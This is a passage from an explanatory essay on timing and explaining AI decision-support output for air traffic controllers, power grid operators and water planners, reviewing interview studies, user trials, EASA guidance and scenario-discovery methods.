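Air traffic controllers already divide their learning between training, live work and review. They train on simulators, where an instructor can pause the traffic and explain. With live traffic, they may have seconds or a few minutes to decide. Afterwards, they can replay the radar recording. An explanation that takes too long to read during live traffic may suit training or review. Similarly, a doctor has no time to read ten reasons when a sepsis alarm sounds, but she could study them in training the week before or go through them the day after.

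Controllers keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. When two aircraft are on course to do so, controllers call it a conflict and resolve it by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb or descend. Several research groups are building decision-support models that propose these instructions or the order in which aircraft should use a runway.

### Who wants a reason, and when

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers (ATCOs) from four countries for between two and three and a half hours each. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy period in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then went through 11 goals a controller might have and asked whether each would call for an explanation. The table shows seven of these goals.

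| The controller's situation | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the event | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Seeing different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting a new system | 3, two of them only on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1, only on request |

Demand was highest for tasks that usually come after the conflict is over, but the controllers ranked reports and talks with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important. With eight people, the differences in ranking could be due to chance. Much of what they wanted for reports was help with paperwork, such as automatic transcripts and references to the regulations.

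While traffic was live, they wanted very little text and control over it. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Several wanted to switch explanations on and off. One thought keywords, such as the two aircraft and their new headings, would be enough. Another preferred text or pictures to sound, which is easy to mishear. Two of the eight said that learning how the AI chooses its solutions matters more after live operations than during them.

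The controllers split evenly over explanations for advice they disagree with. One saw no need for the reasons behind advice already rejected, while another said that an explanation could completely change the decision. An explanation has the most obvious chance of changing what controllers do when they disagree with the advice. Agreeing with the advice is less safe than their answers suggest, because the controller and the AI may both have overlooked a third aircraft.

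These are opinions about an imaginary system. Obaidi and colleagues warned that people tend to say yes to an explanation when offered one, so the seven who declined one when they agreed with the AI are more informative than the eight who wanted one for reports.

Earlier trials with working prototypes are another reason for caution. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project, MAHALO, which varied how much of the AI's reasoning controllers could see and found no main effect. How closely the advice matched the controllers' own way of solving the conflict did matter. In another project, controllers saw charts made with SHAP, LIME and a similar tool to explain predicted take-off delays. They complained about all three because the highlighted inputs had no operational relevance.

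### When two aircraft swap places

Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) designed a runway assistant for the control tower at Alicante, in Spain, starting from how much time a controller has to read. Their paper, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describes how they decided what to show, when, for how long and in what detail. Construal level theory is a psychological account of how people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. Earlier researchers had used it to sort information for military commanders into six levels, from a ten-second summary to a file that takes over an hour to read. The Alicante team cut this to four levels after consulting controllers.

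| Level | Content | When | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Level 1, plus the solution when the sequence changes | During | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the data that led to the change | During | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a log of all changes in the session | After | 1 to 5 minutes |

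Controllers see each aircraft's place in the sequence as a coloured number. They can hover over the number for a brief reason and click on it for the underlying data, so in heavy traffic they can read only the number.

The assistant has two main parts. A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. An optimisation program then looks for the order that lets the last aircraft in the queue finish using the runway as early as possible, within limits that the tower's controllers helped set. The program reruns as the data change, so the sequence may change if an arriving aircraft unexpectedly slows down or a departing one starts its engines.

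Suppose that flight B, which is arriving, is first in the sequence and should land at 10:04. Flight A is waiting to depart at 10:06. B slows down, and the model now expects it at 10:08. The program puts A first, at 10:05. Following the designers' template, the controller would read:

- for A: "Expected time to use the runway: 10:05. 3' before B."
- for B: "Expected time to use the runway: 10:08. New #1: A."

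The controller can read the new order and the three-minute gap at a glance. Fixed rules produce the wording, which prevents the kind of exaggeration that the language models at the Singapore bank produced. But the two lines leave out the cause of the swap, which is that B has slowed down. If the swap came from a faulty speed reading, the controller would have to notice that on the radar or open level 3. Adding the two words "B slower" would show the controller what to check.

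The lines also give the landing time as a single number. A gap of three minutes is comfortable if the estimate is accurate to within 30 seconds, but much less so if it can be off by two minutes. The program also optimises the whole queue, so it may swap the first two aircraft to benefit the sixth, and that reason would be missing from a text about A and B.

Venditti and colleagues report only early sessions with simple prototypes, and they planned a realistic test for the end of 2025. The reading times are design targets for taking in the text. A controller who doubts the text needs more time to check it and choose another order.

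### A heat map of safe and unsafe turns

For conflicts in the air, a picture can show what would happen if the controller did something else, which those two lines can't. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested one with 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts had worked as controllers for an average of 15 years, and most were now instructors. The students were about to finish their training.

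An algorithm tried many changes to the aircraft's paths and kept the best, judged by how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many turns they needed. The plain version of the screen showed only this solution, with the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other version added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked changes that kept the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that didn't. A controller who preferred a left turn to the proposed right turn could see whether it led into a red area.

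The heat map is a different kind of explanation from the delay charts that controllers had complained about. A SHAP chart of a predicted delay shows associations in past records, whereas the heat map shows the calculated effect of an intervention, based on where each aircraft would fly if the controller gave a certain instruction. The calculation doesn't account for a pilot turning late, but it bears directly on the choice the controller has to make. The map still has to be read with some care, because where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass safely only if the other one changes course enough.

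Each participant used both versions, in random order, with a practice scenario before each test scenario. The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical brain activity recorded with an eight-electrode headset. Their index divides the strength of slow "theta" waves at the front of the head, which rises with effort, by the strength of "alpha" waves further back, which falls.

| Measure | Effect of the heat map |
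|---|---|
| Workload index | Lower (p = .034) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = .048) |
| Acceptance, estimated from brain activity | No clear difference (p = .070) |
| Expected effect on own work performance | No difference (p = .620) |

These results are weaker than they look. None of the four outcomes would remain significant after a common correction for multiple testing, which would require p-values below .0125. The heat map accounted for about 2% of the total variation in the workload index, while differences between people accounted for most of it. Lower workload is also ambiguous, since a controller may work less hard because the solution is clear or because she has stopped checking it. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they did not measure either effect.

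In the interviews, students generally preferred the heat map, while experts ended up favouring the plain version and warned that the heat map could clutter the display and hide critical information. Participants thought the extra detail would be more useful in training and planning than with live traffic. Most of the experts had experience of en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports and allows more time to plan, so tower controllers would probably have even less use for a heat map during a shift.

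### How forecasters get to know a model

Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they have to judge a model's output as a storm develops. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service in 2021 and 2022. Each examined one of two new AI products, one that predicted severe hail and one that predicted the type of storm.

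Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information twice, once for learning about a new product and once for using it at work. Seven kinds were essential to at least half of the forecasters in both situations, including how often the product is right, how it fails and how it compares with observations. When learning about a product, they also wanted to know why it works or fails, which data its developers had used and how it had handled past cases. At work, they instead wanted to compare its forecast with those of similar products and see how the forecast had changed over time.

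One forecaster wanted to learn how the model works as "preseason training", rather than on the day of a severe storm. Another wanted to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario".

In the interviews, the forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read about its method, training data, test results and developers, and then rated it again. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three people declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. One forecaster moved from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said that using a product once or twice wouldn't be enough. Experienced forecasters learn over the years which models do better in which kinds of weather, and they adjust the models' output accordingly.

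Higher ratings don't show that the forecasters would use the products well. Most of the information they read was favourable, and a well-written file on a poor model might have raised the ratings too. The more useful finding is that they wanted to see for themselves how a product performs in many situations, which no explanation of a single forecast can show.

### What to move out of the shift

The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study and these forecasters had different jobs and saw different systems, but both groups wanted the longer explanations when they were not making live decisions. Knowledge gained beforehand can also make a short explanation more useful. For example, a controller who has learned that the assistant underestimates landing times in strong headwinds learns more from "B slower".

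Training can also show controllers the assistant's failures sooner than work does. Suppose the runway assistant proposes a bad sequence one time in five during thunderstorms and one time in a hundred otherwise. A controller who rarely works in storms might need years to notice the difference. A training session with 20 recorded storm cases would include about four bad sequences, and 20 cases in calm weather would probably include none. The trainer should choose cases by condition and tell the controllers how common each condition is, or they will think the assistant fails much more often than it does.

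Feedback is harder for controllers to get than for forecasters, who find out whether the hail fell. A controller who turns an aircraft on the AI's advice never sees whether the conflict would have happened. A simulator can replay the recorded traffic without the turn and show how close the aircraft would have come to each other. This is causal evidence of the "assumed cause" kind, because it depends on the assumption that the pilots would otherwise have kept to their course.

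A review after the shift should include some advice that the controller accepted without trouble. If supervisors pick only incidents and overrides, they will miss cases where a controller accepted a bad solution and another aircraft's late departure kept everyone safe only by chance. Reviewing a random sample of five or ten decisions would also show whether controllers still check the advice after months of using it.

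Reports need a stricter standard, because someone may use them to find out what went wrong. Two of the eight controllers liked the idea of AI writing reports that protect them, but a text written to defend a decision is a poor record of it. An investigator needs the system's real reasons, as Sheh and Monteath argued, and a record of what was on the controller's screen at the time. If the developers have updated the model since the event, an explanation generated later may describe a different version from the one the controller used.

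### What European regulators require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes timing in its definition of explainability. Under its March 2024 guidance, as quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, an AI application must give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The FDA, by contrast, treats a lack of time to check clinical software as a reason to regulate it as a device.

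The agency also distinguishes operational explainability, which is for end users such as controllers, from development explainability, which is for the people who design and audit the system. A SHAP analysis of the landing-time model over thousands of flights could give designers and auditors what they need but be useless to controllers.

EASA (2026) told a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It said the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". It also suggested that authorities ask developers whether the role they expect people to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The role may be unrealistic if, for example, a controller has ten seconds to check each change of sequence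 while also talking to pilots.

These principles leave the developer to set and justify a figure for "appropriate timing". EASA is also still revising them. It published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation, where the human user may supervise remotely or not be present at all. When no user is at the screen, explanations from before and after the event matter most.

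Separately, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency says the proposal responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

Two articles in that part of the Act concern explanations. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, so deployers receive much of this information before anyone makes a decision with the system. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits,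 stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article sets a reading time or requires a test of whether explanations improve decisions.

The articles apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows overreliance moving from the ethics assessment to the human factors requirements. That seems a better place for it, because a developer can measure overreliance in a simulator.

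As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act and the aviation regulation, with later dates for high-risk systems, so it is worth checking the amended text before planning around the original dates.

### Writing a requirement for each moment

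Requirements engineering, the part of software development that determines what a system must do, can make "appropriate" specific. The definition by Leue and colleagues has four parts that a developer can fill in: the target group G, the thing to be explained X, the context C and the goal θ. The swap at Alicante needs two requirements. In both, X is the new order and G is the tower's controllers. During the shift, C is heavy traffic with ten seconds to read, and θ is to decide whether to accept the order. At the debriefing, C is a quiet room and θ is to learn when the assistant can be trusted.

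Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of an event from the context in which it is explained. In their example, Bob fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later receives a notification about it on his phone. The same gap exists between a swap at 10:05 and a debriefing at 16:00. The system has to save the earlier context, including the traffic, the data and the text on the screen, or nobody will be able to explain the swap properly at the debriefing.

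Sheh and Monteath distinguish a justification, which explains one decision, from a teaching explanation, which helps people understand how the system behaves in general, for example by showing how late B would have to be before the order changed. They also distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how its training data led it to work that way. If the assistant keeps misjudging one type of aircraft, a developer needs an explanation based on the training data, which might be that it contained only a few aircraft of that type.

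For a runway assistant, the requirements might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Moment and user | What the system provides | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use: controller | Recorded good and bad sequences, sorted by weather and traffic | On new cases, trained controllers spot more bad sequences than untrained ones and reject no more good ones |
| Live: controller | New order, time gap and the event that caused the change, readable in 5 seconds | With some faulty speed readings planted, controllers reject more bad swaps within 10 seconds than with the order alone, and reject no more good ones |
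| After the shift: controller and supervisor | Replay of each change, with the text shown and the data behind it | Reviewers identify the cause of a change within 5 minutes |
| Investigation: investigator or developer | Saved inputs, software version and screen contents | Running the saved version on the saved inputs gives the same sequence |

The live test should also count missed or late answers to pilots' radio calls, because a controller who reads every explanation may catch more bad swaps but do the job worse overall. The fraud analysts took longer over each payment when they had explanations to read, and an aircraft on its final approach can't wait as a payment can.

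## A power grid control room: from the day ahead to real time

A power grid operator can often see an overload coming a day ahead, whereas an air traffic controller may have only minutes to deal with a conflict. The grid operator may work on the overload the afternoon before, again in the morning, and once more when a line is about to exceed its limit. At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, senior operators have a decision-support model called GridOptions that covers up to 24 hours ahead.

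### When a line carries too much power

Congestion occurs when the power flowing through a line or transformer approaches or exceeds what it can safely carry. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observing TenneT operators at work, reports that they normally prevent congestion by keeping enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the failure of any one component. This rule is known as N-1.

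Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 MW each. Together they may carry only 100 MW, because either line must be able to take over the whole load. If they carry 110 MW, each is loaded to 55% of its capacity, but the N-1 loading is 110%. Operators sometimes accept an N-1 loading of up to 120% for a while, knowing that some failures would then cause an overload.

They have several ways to relieve congestion:

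- **Switching:** They open or close connections in a substation, which changes the paths available to the power. Nobody can send power down a chosen line directly, because it divides among the paths according to their electrical properties. Switching is fairly cheap, but it wears the equipment, and the new arrangement has to survive a failure too.
- **Redispatch:** They pay producers to change their output. This costs more and takes longer, because operators have to contact the producers and wait for a reply.
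- **Giving up backup:** They isolate part of the grid to relieve the overload, which leaves that part more vulnerable to another failure.
- **Waiting:** A change in the weather or the electricity price may solve the problem.

### Several strategies instead of one

GridOptions proposes switching strategies. Its search method looks for a range of good but different solutions and scores them on several goals, including little switching and low loadings, both when everything is working and after a failure. One strategy may remove an overload completely but need several switching actions, while another needs only one action but leaves a small overload.

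Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded how operators use the tool. An operator starts with a default strategy, finds the hours with congestion, and opens a table of the lines and transformers that would be overloaded. They then add the proposed strategies and compare their effects in the same kind of table. A drawing of the substation shows which switches to operate, though operators sometimes skip it because they already know which ones.

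The evidence for a strategy is the congestion it would remove, and the evidence against it includes any remaining overloads and the extra switching. This evidence doesn't explain how the algorithm found the strategy, but the operator is choosing what to do to the grid, so knowing the effect of each action is more useful.

The tables, like the air traffic controllers' heat map, show the calculated effects of an intervention. The actual effects may differ if the forecasts of weather, demand or generation are wrong.

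### Why forecasts improve as options run out

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a different kind of support for each of three timeframes:

| | Day ahead | Within the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's task | Explore how forecasts differ | Weigh cost against risk | Narrow the problem and act |
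| Result | Groups of plans for different scenarios | A set of staggered plans | One workable plan |

As a possible overload approaches, uncertainty falls because forecasts of wind, sun and demand usually improve. In real time, operators can measure the flows instead of predicting them. But they also have less time to act, and each remedy still takes as long as before. They can move maintenance to another day if they know about a problem early enough. A few hours before, redispatch may still be possible, but with minutes left, their only options may be switching or giving up backup.

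Acting a day early risks solving a problem that never occurs, while waiting too long rules out the slower remedies. Koster therefore considers the hours in between the best time to settle on a strategy, because the forecasts are fairly reliable by then and operators still have a choice of remedies.

### One overload, three explanations

This example uses the steps in Koster and colleagues' design, but the event and the numbers are invented. The percentages are N-1 loadings, so anything above 100% breaks the N-1 rule.

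At 14:00 on Tuesday, four forecasts predict that solar power will cause congestion at midday on Wednesday, but they differ on where. A line in the north will be overloaded if the morning fog there clears, and the problem will be in the east if it lingers. The operator picks one forecast for each case, asks for strategies for both, and has each strategy tested on the other forecast.

| Strategy | Highest loading if fog clears | Highest loading if fog lingers |
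|---|---|---|
| No switching | 122% | 110% |
| Switch in the north | 103% | 109% |
| Switch in the east | 119% | 95% |
| Switch in both | 106% | 96% |

The useful explanation at this point is that the outcome depends on the fog, and that switching in both places limits the damage whether or not the fog lingers. A recommendation to switch in the north would hide that this hardly helps if the fog lingers. The operator saves the strategies and doesn't switch anything yet.

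**Wednesday, 09:00.** The fog is clearing, so the east is no longer a concern. The latest forecasts for the northern line at 13:00 range from 112% to 122%. Switching in the north is enough up to 118%. Above that, a solar park also has to reduce its output by 40 MW for three hours from noon, which costs €12,000 at €100 per MWh. The park needs 90 minutes' notice.

The operator could order the reduction now, or switch at 11:00 and order it only if the 10:30 forecast is above 118%. If there is a 25% chance of that, this staggered plan costs €3,000 on average instead of €12,000. The risk is that the forecast rises after 10:30, too late to have the reduction in place by noon. The operator needs to see the 118% limit, the 10:30 deadline, the cost and this risk, but no longer needs information about the fog.

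**Wednesday, 12:40.** The 10:30 forecast was below 118%, so the operator only switched in the north. Now a transformer fails, and the loading on the northern line jumps to 117%. The morning's plan assumed that the transformer was working. The operator asks for a new calculation, limited to this region and to five minutes, that also checks whether the grid could survive another failure. The screen might then show:

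"Transformer E2 out since 12:40. Northern line: 117%. Close the southern connection: 94%. One district has no backup until E2 returns."

This gives the operator the problem, the action, its effect and its main drawback. A comparison of Tuesday's forecasts would distract the operator, but it may help anyone who asks the next day why the solar park was still running at full output.

The current version of GridOptions presents information and strategies, but operators can't ask it to try something else. Koster and colleagues' mock-up lets them fix part of a solution, request a new calculation and see how well a saved plan holds up as forecasts change. The tool could then warn them when the plan is about to stop working.

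The design is based on two sessions in a TenneT control room, during which senior and regional operators thought aloud. According to Koster's thesis, the sessions covered parts of two shifts, and control-room experts and engineers helped to develop or check the scenarios. This is a reasonable basis for a first design, but nobody has shown that the design improves decisions.

### An overload that nobody forecast

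Koster saw an operator deal with a real overload that the forecast had missed. The loading on one connection reached 110%, and the operator began to prepare a backup plan. When it rose to 120%, the operator tested two switching options, but neither solved the problem. Redispatch would have taken too long, so the operator isolated part of the grid. That relieved the overload but sacrificed N-1 security. The operator then arranged for two producers to reduce their output as a longer-term solution.

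While waiting for those reductions, the operator looked for the cause by comparing data from several systems. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

Real-time uncertainty was therefore low about how much power was flowing, but not about why. The forecasts did not include reasons for the congestion they predicted, and the system ran them only every one to three hours. A line such as "Declared output 0 MW, measured 70 MW" would have taken seconds to read and might have led the operator to call that facility first. The tool would have had to find the mismatch automatically, because the operator had no time to search for it during the emergency.

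The same false declaration could also distort GridOptions' strategies, since they depend on forecast data. All the strategies on the screen would share the error, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Comparing the forecast with current measurements would be a better check.

### What the operators' scores measured

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks and answered questions about trust. Three of them then did a few larger tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

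| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every small task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The researchers had listed the correct actions for each task beforehand, so the results show that operators could navigate the tool, but not whether they chose good strategies.

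The researchers chose two of the three operators for the second part because they had done well in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect their ratings. They included the third, who had done less well, as a check. All three gave similar ratings, but three people are too few to represent the whole group reliably. A workload of zero in a calm test is also weak evidence of the workload on a day with several overloads at once. Two of the five researchers worked at TenneT, which is another reason for an independent test.

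Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no session included a poor suggestion from the AI, so an operator who accepted every strategy without checking it could have done as well as one who checked. The study therefore provides no evidence about overreliance. It also did not compare decisions with and without the tool, so it does not show whether the tool improved them.

TenneT could replay past cases with planted errors, such as a false output declaration, among sound ones. Suppose each of the eight operators judged ten faulty cases, five with GridOptions and five with their usual tools. That would give 40 decisions with GridOptions and 40 without. Even if the decisions were independent, this would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 80% in the share of errors caught. A smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed, so to detect one TenneT would need more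 cases or operators from other companies.

### Bluster and Prudence

Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", an approach proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023). Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it gives a recommendation and then reasons to accept it.

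Miller argues that this makes people fixate on the recommendation and gives them little help if they disagree. Experts tend to think of a few likely answers and then test them. In a study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

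A tool for diagnosing skin lesions could work this way. In Miller's example, it narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor chooses one to examine and sees the evidence for it (the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding) and against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape and itchiness). She can then examine the other two in the same way.

GridOptions does part of this by offering several strategies with evidence about each, but an operator who has another idea has to test it in a different system. The interface that Koster and colleagues propose would come closer to Prudence because it would also test operators' own ideas.

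Only three of more than 100 people at a talk told Miller they preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence, since people in the food experiments didn't always decide better with the explanations they preferred. Miller also warns that people may ignore the evidence, that studying it takes mental effort, and that the approach suits infrequent decisions with time to explore. The approach therefore fits Tuesday afternoon much better than 12:40 on Wednesday, but a tool could still save time in an emergency by ruling out options that won't work.

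### Two tests of evidence for and against

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. A further group saw only the evidence about the AI's prediction, not the prediction itself.

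| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also gave more accurate probabilities than the other groups, without taking longer. But in a follow-up study, the evidence for one house favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose it. Withholding the recommendation therefore doesn't protect people from a mistake in the evidence.

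The AI was wrong about half of the houses, so resisting it was unusually valuable. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing them evidence on all three prices would reduce the total of these two kinds of error only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would make about 23 such errors per 100 decisions when shown a recommendation and 27 when shown evidence on all three prices. The real threshold is probably below 76%, because people who reject a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

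Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, obtained less favourable results. In the experiment, 375 online participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Accuracy is given as a Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a lower score is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

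| What people saw | Brier score | Time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 s |

The last version was Kornowicz's test of Miller's approach. It had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Participants also took longer with it than with the recommendation alone, and that difference was significant. Only 63% of those with the buttons opened the evidence every time.

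The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why their results conflict. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz showed it only on request. Kornowicz's AI was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone, so they had little to gain from using it. Each participant made just four judgements, so the results are noisy.

Both studies used lay participants and evidence based on statistical associations, such as the link between a university degree and income. Grid operators know the system well and see the calculated effects of actions they could take, so neither the favourable nor the unfavourable result necessarily applies to them.

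### Why wasn't the cheapest generator running?

An optimisation program can also produce results that look wrong. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, consider programs that decide which generators should run. A generator's owner may ask why a more expensive competitor ran instead. Their method looks for the smallest change in demand that would have led to the result the owner expected:

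minimise ‖d − d₀‖₁, such that x is a cheapest feasible plan for demand d, and x is in X.

Here d₀ is the actual demand at each place, d is the changed demand, x is the plan for the generators and X is the set of plans the owner would have expected. The expression ‖d − d₀‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes. The calculation is difficult because the program has to find the best plan again for every change in demand it tries.

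In an example with five connected places, the cheapest generator could produce 500 MW but ran at only 234 MW. The user asked why it hadn't produced at least 400 MW. The answer was that demand at one place would have had to be 190 MW instead of 140 MW. The extra demand would have relieved congestion on one line and let the cheap generator replace some of the output of more expensive ones. An engineer might have looked at a different line first, because extra capacity there would have saved the most money.

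In another example, a cheaper generator stayed off in the morning because it couldn't increase its output fast enough to keep up with rising demand. If demand at 7:00 had been about 18 MW lower, the program would have used it.

The program's output is a plan of action, unlike a credit score, so a different demand would have changed which generators ran, as long as the operator followed the plan. The owner still can't act on the explanation, because they can't add 50 MW of demand somewhere else on the grid.

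Fritz and Bukhsh address questions from owners and regulators about past decisions, so the answer can usually wait. A related calculation could help operators before the event by showing how much the load can rise before a plan fails, like the 118% limit in the invented example. Fritz and Bukhsh's experiments measured how quickly the method finds an answer and how small a change it finds, so operators would still need to test whether such an answer helps them.

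### Open-source tools for real time

TenneT also contributes to AINETUS, a set of open-source AI tools for grid operators that came out of the European research project AI4REALNET. The set includes an interface for operators, a grid simulator, an alarm function and agents that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning (AI4REALNET, 2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now available worldwide.

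The AINETUS project currently focuses on switching and redispatch in real time, according to the *AINETUS* page of its host, LF Energy. The tools are meant to recommend actions, explain them and show how certain the AI is. The page lists the project's stage as "Sandbox" and reports no trial with operators. There seems to be no published trial from 2026 either, although a grid company could have run one privately.

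Researchers could use the simulator to test the explanations on operators with planted faults, without endangering the grid.

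## Water planning over decades

Unlike a grid operator, who finds out the next day whether a plan worked, a water agency may wait 30 years. By then it is too late to correct the model or undo the investments. Water planners have months to read an explanation, so the difficulty is deciding what it should contain.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency (IEUA) treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in western San Bernardino County, California. In 2005 its region got slightly more than half its water from the ground, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. The agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025, but it had not considered how climate change might affect that plan. *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation,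 examined the question with the agency.

### One plan, 200 futures

The researchers used robust decision making, a method for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely different futures are. It looks for a plan that does reasonably well in many plausible futures, instead of the best plan for one forecast. At IEUA it worked roughly like this:

1. The team listed what could go differently from the plan, including temperature, rainfall, the effect of climate change on imports, the share of rain that percolates into the groundwater, the success of the recycling programme and future costs.
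2. A simulation of the region's water supply and demand calculated what would happen up to 2040 under 200 combinations of these factors. Rainfall declined in all 200.
3. The team marked the plan as failing wherever the total cost of supply and shortages exceeded $3.75 billion. That limit allowed costs up to 20% above what the agency would expect if all its assumptions held.
4. A statistical program searched for a short rule that described the failures. This step is called scenario discovery.
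5. The team changed the plan and ran the futures again.

The existing plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. It was likely to fail when rainfall dropped a lot, climate change reduced imports a lot, and less rain percolated into the groundwater, all at the same time.

### Coverage and density

A rule describes a plan's failures well if it covers most of them and includes few futures in which the plan succeeds. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures, and the rule is "rainfall falls by more than 10% and imports fall by more than 15%". If 180 futures fit the rule and the plan fails in 150 of them, the rule covers 75% of the failures (150 of 200), and 83% of the futures that fit it are failures (150 of 180).

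- Coverage is the share of all failures that the rule picks out: 150 / 200 = 75%.
- Density is the share of the futures it picks out that are failures: 150 / 180 = 83%.

A rule's density has to be compared with the overall failure rate, which is 20% here. In the IEUA runs the plan failed 60% of the time, so a rule with a density of 60% would have been no better than chance at picking out failures.

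Adding a condition usually raises density and lowers coverage. If the rule also requires percolation to fall, it might pick out 100 futures, 96 of them failures. Density rises to 96%, but coverage drops to 48%, so the rule now misses more than half of the failures. The longer rule is also harder to remember.

The usual search program, PRIM, starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one input to raise the share of failures among the futures that remain. In the example, it might begin by removing the wettest tenth. If the plan never fails in those 100 futures, the failure rate rises from 20% of all 1,000 to 22% of the remaining 900. The user then decides which cut to stop at.

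In a worked example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, the manual for a free software package, repeated cutting produced a rule with a density of 100%. The example had 882 runs, of which 89 were cases of interest. But the rule had six conditions and a coverage of only 51%, and a planner would probably prefer a shorter rule with a few false alarms. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, gives a coverage of 70% for the three-part rule at IEUA. This figure is best treated as rough because it depends on where the analyst stopped cutting.

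A density of 83% doesn't mean that the plan has an 83% chance of failing if the conditions occur. The analyst chose which futures to simulate and how many of each kind, and those proportions may not match how likely each kind is.

### Why explain the failures and not a forecast?

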